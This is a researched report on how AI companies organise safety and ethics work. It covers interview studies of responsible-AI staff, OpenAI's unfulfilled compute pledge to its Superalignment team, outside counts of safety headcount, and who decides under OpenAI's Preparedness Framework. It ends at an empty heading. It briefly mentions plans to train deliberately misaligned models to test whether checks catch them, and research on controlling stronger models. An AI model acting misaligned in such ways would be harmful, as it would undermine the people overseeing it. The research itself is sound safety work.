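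Champions take on the role because they are interested in the subject or already lead in it. Whether they have time for it must depend largely on whether a manager reduces the workload of their main job, as with the UN's focal points. Microsoft lists training, along with governance processes and policy requirements, as part of how it puts responsible AI into practice. According to Microsoft's *People of AI feeling an enormous responsibility to get it right*, Sridhar Sriram coordinates the worldwide programme, so champions also have someone to turn to outside their own teams. Microsoft adds that its IT organisation has set up its own team of champions.

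These are the company's own descriptions of the role. They do not tell us how often a champion's warning has changed a product.

### Four interview studies

Researchers have interviewed responsible-AI staff at many companies about their work, mostly on condition of anonymity. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with offices in California and more than 1,000 employees, and also drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. They call these staff "ethics owners" because, in corporate language, the person responsible for a project owns it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, and then held a workshop on the early results.

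Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and events. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. The four studies therefore describe the field before the EU's AI Act became law.

None of the samples is representative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. The interviewees also came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, so accounts of the product managers' reasons are mostly second-hand. The later studies borrowed concepts from the earlier ones, which makes their agreement slightly weaker evidence. Still, staff at many companies described much the same difficulties.

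### Whose job is it?

Ethics owners often did not know where in the company they belonged. Their work touched on law, product design, research, content moderation and corporate social responsibility. Metcalf and colleagues heard debates about whether ethics owners should report to a technical executive or to someone such as the chief executive or chief lawyer. An ethics owner without a settled reporting line has no obvious person to raise objections with.

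Of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 had no official role and volunteered their time on top of their jobs, and 14 worked alone. When one of them raised algorithmic fairness, colleagues asked, "Whose job is this?" Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers by doing it. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had shown the need for one by investigating possible bias in models being prepared for release.

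Product teams had little reason to take the work over. One ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that technology companies reward their employees for revenue, launches and user engagement. A participant in the study by Ali and colleagues thought that adding an ethics measure to these targets "would have just changed everything", but such measures are hard to define. Engineers who received a fairness tool asked what score they had to reach, 80 or 85 per cent, and often there was no clear answer. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that slowing the platform down would cost less than the harm it prevented. He never saw strong enough proof, and without it the company carried on as before.

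The practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study wanted mandatory reviews before release, product-team targets that included responsible-AI goals, and performance reviews that counted responsible-AI work. At the workshop, 13 small groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and they did not have to run a company where so many people could stop a project.

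### Working by persuasion

The people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed found most product teams friendly, but they lacked the authority to require changes and the money to make changes themselves, so they relied on tact. Dave (a pseudonym) found out who had the most influence in a product team and made sure that the right people were in the room when he presented his results. Another interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. A third had to message engineers often enough to get answers but not so often that she annoyed them.

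This worked, but unevenly, because staff put their effort into the teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that did not. The least careful teams therefore probably got the least scrutiny. One director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racially biased algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Only one of the six who replied had. The sample is tiny, but it is a useful check on the ethics staff's accounts of themselves.

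Reorganisations made persuasion harder. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what his predecessors had already tried. When a new manager arrives, staff who rely on acquaintances have to start again because they have no written mandate that would carry over.

Speaking up also carried a personal risk. Dave left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics because he expected he would one day have to tell a team to cancel a launch, and he would have no protection if he did. Others thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported. Dismissal protection like that of data protection officers might have kept Dave in the job, though it would not have given him power over a launch.

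### Which products the teams reach

The teams in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues belonged to product or engineering divisions, in groups that built internal tools or shared systems for machine learning. They were close to the technical work but had no product of their own. One participant said the team was supposed to "go out and find the products to work with".

The responsible-AI staff generally chose products with many users, models whose output fed into many other systems, and small problems they could fix quickly. They also got involved in crises, when managers suddenly gave them more freedom. One team was focusing on 20 high-priority products and hoped to extend the work to the whole company within five years. Choosing work this way is sensible for a small team, but it leaves out problems that affect few people. An engineer who wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement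 met resistance because it was too small a share of all content to affect the product team's main targets.

Being close to the shared systems gave the teams one advantage. They could build a fairness measure into the platform engineers use to compare two versions of a product, so that every engineer saw the result beside the business figures. However, as one participant said, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring takes nothing away from the product.

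Some companies had made the review compulsory, with several checkpoints and named people to approve each stage. One participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part when the review was still optional. Once it was required, product teams expected it and had to think about possible harms in advance.

### Three months before a launch

Even a compulsory review can leave a known problem in place. One applied scientist in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, who worked at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, gave accounts that together show how this happens, though they may come from more than one launch.

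The company brought the scientist in to reduce the risks of a high-priority product. The team was told that it had three months before the product shipped and that "it doesn't matter what you find". Testing was difficult because product teams did not always provide a version that matched the one customers would use. When they did not, the ethics team had to write its own scripts to collect the product's output.

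During work on a generative AI product, an ethics team concluded that people could misuse certain sensitive inputs and outputs, and asked the product team to restrict them. The product team refused because it saw the function as an exciting feature to sell. Restricting it would have meant giving up a definite benefit to prevent a harm that was still hypothetical. After negotiation, the product team accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the product but kept the disputed function. The ethics team could do nothing more because the product team had the final say.

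The product team refused the change because it made the product less attractive, not because the evidence was weak or the change was too much work. More protected time would have allowed better tests, and a budget for engineers would have reduced the work, but neither would have addressed that objection. Earlier access might have helped more. Staff told Ali and colleagues that their suggestions could shape a product during its design, but caused a scramble if they came after engineers had trained the model. But the product team might have wanted the function just as much at the start.

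The outcome would have been different if the scientist had had the right to delay the launch until someone outside the product team settled the dispute. The product team would then have had to justify the function to that person, and could not have won simply by refusing.

The result would then have depended on who that person was. A senior data analyst interviewed by McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) in *Trust and Transparency in AI* said that in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts present options for trading off profit and bias to senior leaders, who choose mainly by their financial targets. A right to delay is therefore most useful if the dispute goes to someone whose success does not depend on the launch.

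The scientist was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but did not ask for a veto and thought product managers should make the decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several other participants also saw their role as providing information. This view is reasonable for ordinary trade-offs, and it is compatible with a right to delay, because the scientist still would not make the decision.

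Company lawyers already had something close to a veto. Another participant said a single lawyer could override any executive by calling a change a legal requirement. But this helped only with harms that the law covered. A product manager on an ethics team saw "virtually no way" to get fairness work done when it would hurt the product's results and there was no legal risk.

### When the sponsor leaves

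Some practitioners prefer a flexible role to a fixed one. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, most people with official roles said they benefited from being able to shape the job as circumstances changed. In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, informal conversations and workshops led to productive projects, while some product teams resented outsiders who told them "what's right on our platform". A friendly adviser may also hear about plans that a team would keep from an inspector. Microsoft prefers informing to policing, apparently for a similar reason.

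The argument is strongest for new kinds of products, where nobody yet knows what a rule should require. The reviews that began as optional gave both sides time to learn before leaders made them compulsory. Good relations in those companies made formal power easier to introduce, but did not replace it.

Good relations depend on particular people. Participants at several companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team had gained money and staff because a leader personally backed it. One engineer said that the teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight". Several participants lost their jobs before the study began or after their interview. At one company, a senior ethics employee was among those who lost their jobs, and a colleague informally volunteered to do some of the work. Gender focal persons in Uganda were in a similar position when scientists consulted them only after donors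 had asked questions.

Companies can also eliminate formal teams. In March 2023, journalists reported that Microsoft had eliminated its Ethics and Society team. The team's job was to tie the company's AI principles closely to product design, according to Neowin's *Microsoft emphasizes responsible AI principles after laying off ethical AI team*. Seven people lost their jobs and most of the team moved elsewhere in the company, according to *Microsoft Said To Be Hiring for Responsible AI Efforts* (Mackie, 2023). Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's responsible-AI work, said that experience of which structures were most effective had guided the decision. She may be right, since the central office survived and can set rules for every product, but it is further from the designers the team was supposed to influence.

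None of the four studies followed a team before and after its sponsor left, so the evidence is what participants remembered and feared. It still favours formal power on this point. If a review is compulsory, the next product manager has to complete it even if everyone who introduced it has left. A new executive can abolish the review but has to decide to, whereas an informal arrangement ends when people stop answering messages.

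### Compliance after the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It places the main responsibility for an AI system on the provider, the company that builds or modifies the system and puts it on the market. Inside companies, however, departments still disagreed about who was responsible for compliance. McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, in jobs from cybersecurity to marketing. Some described departments that saw compliance as paperwork that distracted from their real goals and thought another department should do it. Most of the interviewees were not ethics staff, so their accounts are only roughly comparable with the earlier studies.

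Three of the 15 mentioned new AI councils or steering committees with members from several departments. It is too early to say whether these will do as well as the diversity committees in American companies.

Rewards had changed more clearly. Participants in the earlier studies complained that nobody rewarded their work, while some in the 2025 study said bonuses often depended on goals such as obtaining compliance certificates. This gives staff a reason to get a system through the assessment, whether or not it is safe. Participants said people could do the bare minimum, or even lie, to obtain a certificate, and that external auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. Tests for bias were typically still informal and depended on somebody's personal interest.

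Microsoft has made its process more formal. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company's refreshed internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, separate core requirements from additional safeguards for riskier uses. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a tool in the IT organisation now logs every AI project, guides developers from the first impact assessment to the final review, and organises the champions' part in the process. One reason is that many engineering teams now build AI agents, and the company wants to evaluate every agent the same way before anyone uses it. A champion could hardly know all these teams personally, so a compulsory log gives better access to information than good relations would.

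## OpenAI's compute pledge to its Superalignment team, and what companies now disclose

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged compute to its Superalignment team. The responsible-AI staff in the interview studies had rarely received such a definite promise. Within a year OpenAI had disbanded the team, and people who had worked on it said it never received most of the compute.

### The announcement

OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead it. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The team would focus on superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, which OpenAI believed could arrive within the decade. Existing alignment methods relied on people to supervise the AI, and OpenAI expected these methods to fail once people could no longer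 judge whether the AI's work was good.

The team's plan required a lot of compute. It was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a human researcher, and then run it at very large scale to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI gave the effort four years. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would search models automatically for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

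OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". Read strictly, this promised the compute to the problem, so other teams might have used some of it. But a shorter version at the top of the announcement omits the four years and promises the 20 per cent to "this effort", right after introducing the team. Most readers took the compute to be for the team. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

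### What the team received

In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said the team never got anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

OpenAI researchers who needed more compute between budget meetings could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. According to the same sources, the company's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more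 powerful one, but one source told Kahn that the team's more ambitious ideas had stalled for lack of compute.

Five of the sources said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and soon had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work after Altman came back. The sources described him as the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. If the five are right, the team's compute depended on one executive's standing, much as ethics teams elsewhere depended on a sponsor. Another source thought that the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would mean that even Sutskever, as chief scientist, could not get OpenAI to keep its promise.

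Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's posts on X, where he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time. In another post, which Kahn quotes, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

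OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the 20 per cent, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They also described a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This research strategy is defensible and might justify a smaller budget for superalignment, but it does not explain why OpenAI had refused the team's requests while the pledge still stood.

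The team's compute was in the news again in April 2026, after Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They discussed it with a Lawfare editor in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. According to the extracts in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, they reported that the team's actual resources were between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, a figure they attribute to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team added that most of its compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed the company was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

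The figure is thus an estimate by insiders, and Farrow and Marantz do not cite an internal budget. Some of their four sources may have spoken to Kahn, who kept his sources anonymous, so the two reports may not be independent. But the accounts agree, and according to the later report, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, which is hard to reconcile with a kept promise.

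Farrow and Marantz also quote Leike as calling the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". The promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which would have given researchers a strong reason to stay at OpenAI. OpenAI got this benefit as soon as it announced the pledge, while the cost would have fallen over the next four years. Meyer and Rowan's theory of formal structure predicts that organisations will often be in this position.

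Outsiders learned about the missing compute only because several people took a financial risk by talking. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the shares in the company they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

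### What "20 per cent" could mean

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 per cent. The pledge might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Journalists also described the pledge differently at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as 20 per cent of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". The Post's wording omits "to date", so a reader could easily take it to include compute that OpenAI had yet to buy.

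This example uses invented numbers to show how much the team's compute depends on how the pledge is read. It assumes that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, so 20 per cent is 20 units. It also assumes that the company's compute triples every year, from 100 units in the first year to 2,700 in the fourth. The table shows what the team would receive each year, with its share of the company's compute that year in brackets.

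| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute at the company | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units in total, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
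| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

The most generous reading gives the team 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "to date" rule out the last row, since they tie the pledge to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Under any of the other readings, growth soon makes the team's share very small. Twenty units are a fifth of the company's compute when it makes the promise, but half a per cent of the 4,000 units it uses over the four years. A company that expects to grow fast can therefore announce a large percentage while committing a small share of the compute it will later use.

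Kahn's sources said that the team never came close to 20 per cent, but on the table's even schedule it would have received only 5 per cent in the first year. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 per cent is more damaging because it is well below 5 per cent. Even if OpenAI's compute had already doubled by the time the sources had in mind, that figure would equal 2 to 4 per cent of the July 2023 amount, which is still below 5 per cent. On the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the last year, however, 1 per cent would have been exactly on track. OpenAI could have claimed in early 2024 that it was following that schedule, and nobody outside the company could have proved it wrong.

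That defence became much harder to make after OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, because the team could no longer receive 17 units in its fourth year. OpenAI could still have given the remaining compute to other teams working on the same problem, which the wording of the pledge allowed. But Murati reportedly called the commitment unrealistic, which she is unlikely to have done if she thought OpenAI was on schedule. OpenAI most likely broke the pledge on any reasonable reading, though the vague wording made this hard to establish while the team still existed.

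### How to make a pledge checkable

OpenAI's pledge had a percentage and a period of four years, but outsiders needed more than that to check it.

The percentage first needs a clear base. Compute "secured to date" could mean chips already running, chips on order, or capacity that a cloud provider has agreed to supply later. The percentage also depends on whether the company counts chips or the work they can do. Suppose a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each new chip does three times as much work as an old one. A safety team with 20 of the old chips has 20 per cent of the chips but 10 per cent of the capacity. If the New Yorker's source is right about the oldest cluster, the Superalignment team's share of capacity was smaller than its share of chips.

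The pledge should also state its *period*, with a first and last day, and a *schedule* with a minimum for each year or quarter. With a schedule, the team can see a shortfall after a few months and complain about it while there is still time, and the company can't just promise to catch up later.

Someone must have the authority to release the promised compute. Leike and Sutskever led the team, but they had to request capacity in the quarterly budget and again whenever they needed more. The executives who refused were also responsible for OpenAI's other research and technology. A dedicated budget would have let the team's leaders make these decisions. They might have chosen badly, but the company had appointed them because it trusted their judgement on this subject.

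Finally, the company has to publish a *report* of how much compute was available to the team and how much it used. Both numbers are necessary because the team might use little compute for lack of good experiments to run, which doesn't break the company's promise, or because managers refused its requests, which gives the team reason to complain.

A checkable version of OpenAI's promise might have read: "Each year from 1 August 2023 to 31 July 2027, the heads of the Superalignment team may use 5 per cent of the yearly processing capacity that OpenAI had under contract on 5 July 2023. They decide which experiments to run. Every August, an outside auditor will publish how much capacity was available to them and how much they used." This is the least ambitious even schedule in the table, and it would have attracted less attention than a promise of 20 per cent. But the researchers would have known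 what they were entitled to, and a journalist could have checked in August 2024 whether they had received it.

Such a rigid promise is open to reasonable objections. Research needs vary, and 25 people may be unable to use a fifth of a large company's chips at once, leaving expensive hardware idle. The team's leaders could avoid this by lending unused capacity to other teams and taking it back when they need it. Companies also prefer to keep their total compute secret from competitors, but an auditor could confirm the percentage without publishing the total.

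What counts as safety research is harder to define. Goldman (2024) points out in *Exodus at OpenAI* that researchers working on how to control future AI also produced some of the best methods for controlling present models, such as keeping them from writing malware. A training run that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests also makes it a better product. A company could meet a target by counting such runs as safety work, without giving its safety researchers any more compute. A pledge to a named team whose leaders choose the experiments is harder to meet this way than a pledge to "safety" in general.

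### What companies disclose about safety staff

It is hard to find a current figure from any large AI developer for the share of its compute that goes to safety research. The available figures on safety staff come from outside the companies.

In the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (also run by Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), Olson (2026) tried to find out how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to provide numbers, so Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai used software to collect LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and looked for staff whose work included making models follow human values, keeping them secure, or preventing them from harming users' mental health.

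Glass.ai found 373 people at the four companies, a little over 3 per cent of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000. It attributed 119 of them, almost a third, to Anthropic.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Glass.ai probably missed people who do not describe their work online, as Olson acknowledges. But it counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people are hardly full-time safety staff. The 11,000 also seem to include all the companies' employees, so the share would be higher among research staff alone, though it is impossible to say by how much.

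OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. She concluded that safety might not be the priority the companies claim it is. Their refusal is weak evidence for this, since she also notes that AI companies are secretive about how they develop their models and what data they use. But the companies can't expect outsiders to accept that the estimates are too low if they won't give the correct figures.

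The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, took a broader approach in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey of the companies with nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies from A to F. The table combines the results for five American and British developers with their replies to Olson.

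| Company | Reply to Olson on safety staff | Answered the institute's survey | Governance grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 119 is too low; no figure | Yes | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | "Large and growing teams"; no figure | Yes | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | An "extensive team"; no figure | Yes | C− | C |
| Meta | Not part of her count | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | No reply | No | F | F |

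The index grades companies on 37 indicators, including whistleblowing, outside testing and technical safety research, but has no separate indicator for safety headcount or compute. A company could therefore score well with a small safety team that publishes a lot.

The Future of Life Institute reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, partly because the company did not answer the survey. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer either. xAI may have safety staff whom outsiders can't see, and Glass.ai included the company in its count. But a customer or regulator who wanted to rely on such a team would have no information to judge it by, and xAI could easily name the team's head and its members' duties.

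The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain dangers, which is a reason to be careful with new promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have replaced them. Outsiders could identify these changes by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' published policies. OpenAI had no such policy for the Superalignment compute, only a sentence in an announcement, and outsiders could not see the budget.

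### Who counts as safety staff

Anthropic told Olson that safety was embedded across all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". It said the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people there whose day job is reducing the risks of advanced AI. If so, any count of people with "safety" in their job description will miss much of the work.

A hypothetical company with 2,000 employees shows how much the counts can differ. It has 60 people on dedicated safety teams. Another 300 engineers spend a fifth of their time on safety work such as testing models before release, which is equivalent to 60 full-time posts. A further 40 people protect the company's models from theft.

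- If only the dedicated teams count, the company has 60 safety staff, or 3 per cent.
- If the engineers' time counts too, it has the equivalent of 120, or 6 per cent.
- If everyone whose work touches on safety or security counts, it has 400, or 20 per cent.

All three figures are correct, but a critic will probably quote the first and the company's press office the last. Estimates of time often involve guesswork too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts people working on AI safety worldwide, relies on guesses about what fraction of the staff at each non-technical organisation worked on the subject, and acknowledges that some may be too high.

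OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team of about 25 people in 2024, but its safety research shrank by less than that number suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Goldman that some of the team's members had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. He said that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most economically valuable work), and that about 16 were left by August. His count excluded colleagues who worked on the safety of existing products.

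There is a good case for spreading safety work through a company. Responsible-AI staff in central teams often had to persuade product engineers to accept changes, whereas an engineer on the product team can make them directly. Headcount alone can also be a poor measure of what a safety team contributes. Olson mentions that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", the 84 pages of moral guidelines for its Claude models, and that about a dozen people at DeepMind did most of the protein research that won a Nobel Prize. She uses both examples to argue that companies get a lot of publicity for small investments, but they also suggest that a few people with the right task and enough compute can achieve a great deal.

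Embedded safety work is easier to lose, though. If a launch is late, the engineers in the invented company may stop spending a fifth of their time on safety without any change in headcount. People on a dedicated team have no launch of their own to prioritize. Managers may also start to describe more ordinary work as safety work. Tech Brew reported that Altman told The New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and almost any improvement to a model could be called safety-adjacent.

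A company that spreads safety work across its teams could still publish each year how many people work on safety full time and how many full-time posts the part-time work adds up to, with a definition of what it counted. Managers would have to estimate the second number, and some may be unable to, like the UN entities that could not say what their gender focal points cost. Anthropic should at least be able to supply the first number, since it told Olson that 119 was materially too low.

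## OpenAI's safety leadership, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets the rules on whether safety staff can stop a model, which headcounts and budgets do not show. It lets safety staff assess and advise but leaves the final decision to the chief executive. The people in the main safety posts changed often between 2023 and 2026. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training and held back a planned model, so outsiders can now compare the written rules with some difficult decisions.

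### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from December 2023, still applied when OpenAI rated a new model, Astra, in September 2026. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research.

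Each kind has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger considerably worse, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper investigation. If it has, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm and which safeguard would prevent each case. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes.

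| Person or body | What they may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assess the model and its safeguards, and recommend a decision | Cannot delay or veto |
| Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Make all final decisions and accept remaining risks | The board may reverse them |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Review decisions and demand reports | The framework gives the power of reversal to the full board |
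| Any employee | Report a suspected violation, and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation | OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information |

The Safety Advisory Group has good access to information but little independence. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may decide without it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", which prevents it from blocking a release by never finishing its review. A deadline would also have prevented this, while leaving the group a short right to delay. Under the current rule, the chief executive may release a model on Monday even if the group asked for more tests on Friday. A member who often objects also has no protection against losing the seat when the year ends.

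OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning internally, but does not promise to publish a recommendation that the chief executive rejects. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion policy on its legal obligations, adds that the company documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and that the group's recommendations inform this justification. An investigator with access to these files could therefore see whether management followed the advice.

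### What the attorneys general added

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, under the control of a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied that the change respected the charity's mission, and they obtained commitments on safety. Under the most important one, the Safety and Security Committee can now require extra safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

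The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings. This arrangement is a clear improvement on the committee's first months. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and politics, the committee's original members in May 2024 included Sam Altman, the chief executive, as well as the chief scientist and the heads of Preparedness and security. These people would have been reviewing decisions they had made or helped prepare. By September 2024, Altman had left the committee and OpenAI had announced Kolter as chair.

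The new power lets a committee outside OpenAI's management stop a launch. This matters because risk officers with a direct line to the board were associated with better results at American banks. But the committee depends on management for most of its information. Its power to halt also refers expressly to releases, while OpenAI's most serious known incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. The committee oversees safety practices in development too, but reviewing them is a weaker power than stopping a training run.

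### Who held the posts

The table lists the main changes in OpenAI's safety posts and teams.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Aleksander Madry becomes the first head of the Preparedness team |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave, and OpenAI disbands the Superalignment team |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Madry to other research; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela takes over Preparedness |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigns; OpenAI disbands his team |
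| November 2024 | Lilian Weng leaves; Johannes Heidecke succeeds her as head of safety systems that year |
| About March 2025 | Candela moves to a team working on healthcare, and the Preparedness post falls vacant |
| December 2025 | OpenAI advertises the post |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro becomes Head of Preparedness |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team; its leader, Josh Achiam, becomes chief futurist |
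| July 2026 | Heidecke leaves; safety teams move under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety; Saachi Jain becomes interim head of safety systems |
| August 2026 | The Financial Times reports the end of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, who has left OpenAI, criticises its safety culture in The Atlantic |

Only some of these people gave reasons for their moves. Candela wrote that management had taken him further and further from hands-on work. Brundage cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for resigning, according to Obsolete. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reports that Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, who was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, also left in the summer of 2026. It warns against assuming that everyone left over a shared disagreement. The reports on Heidecke's departure give no motive.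 The turnover is therefore better evidence about continuity than about what the people who left thought of OpenAI.

Continuity was poor at Preparedness, which had three heads in less than three years and none for about ten months. One former employee told Obsolete that even insiders could not easily find out which safety promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them, or who was responsible for them, all of which a new head would have needed to know.

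Work under the framework continued despite the vacancy. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes the advertised job as leading the framework's technical strategy and execution. Yet in June 2025, with the post empty, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more outside testing because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, so other people must have been doing much of the job. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had spread preparedness work over several teams and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson described the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, as "functionally heading up all of the governance work". In 2025 she may well have had more influence over risk assessments than a Head of Preparedness would have, although her post attracted far less attention.

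### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

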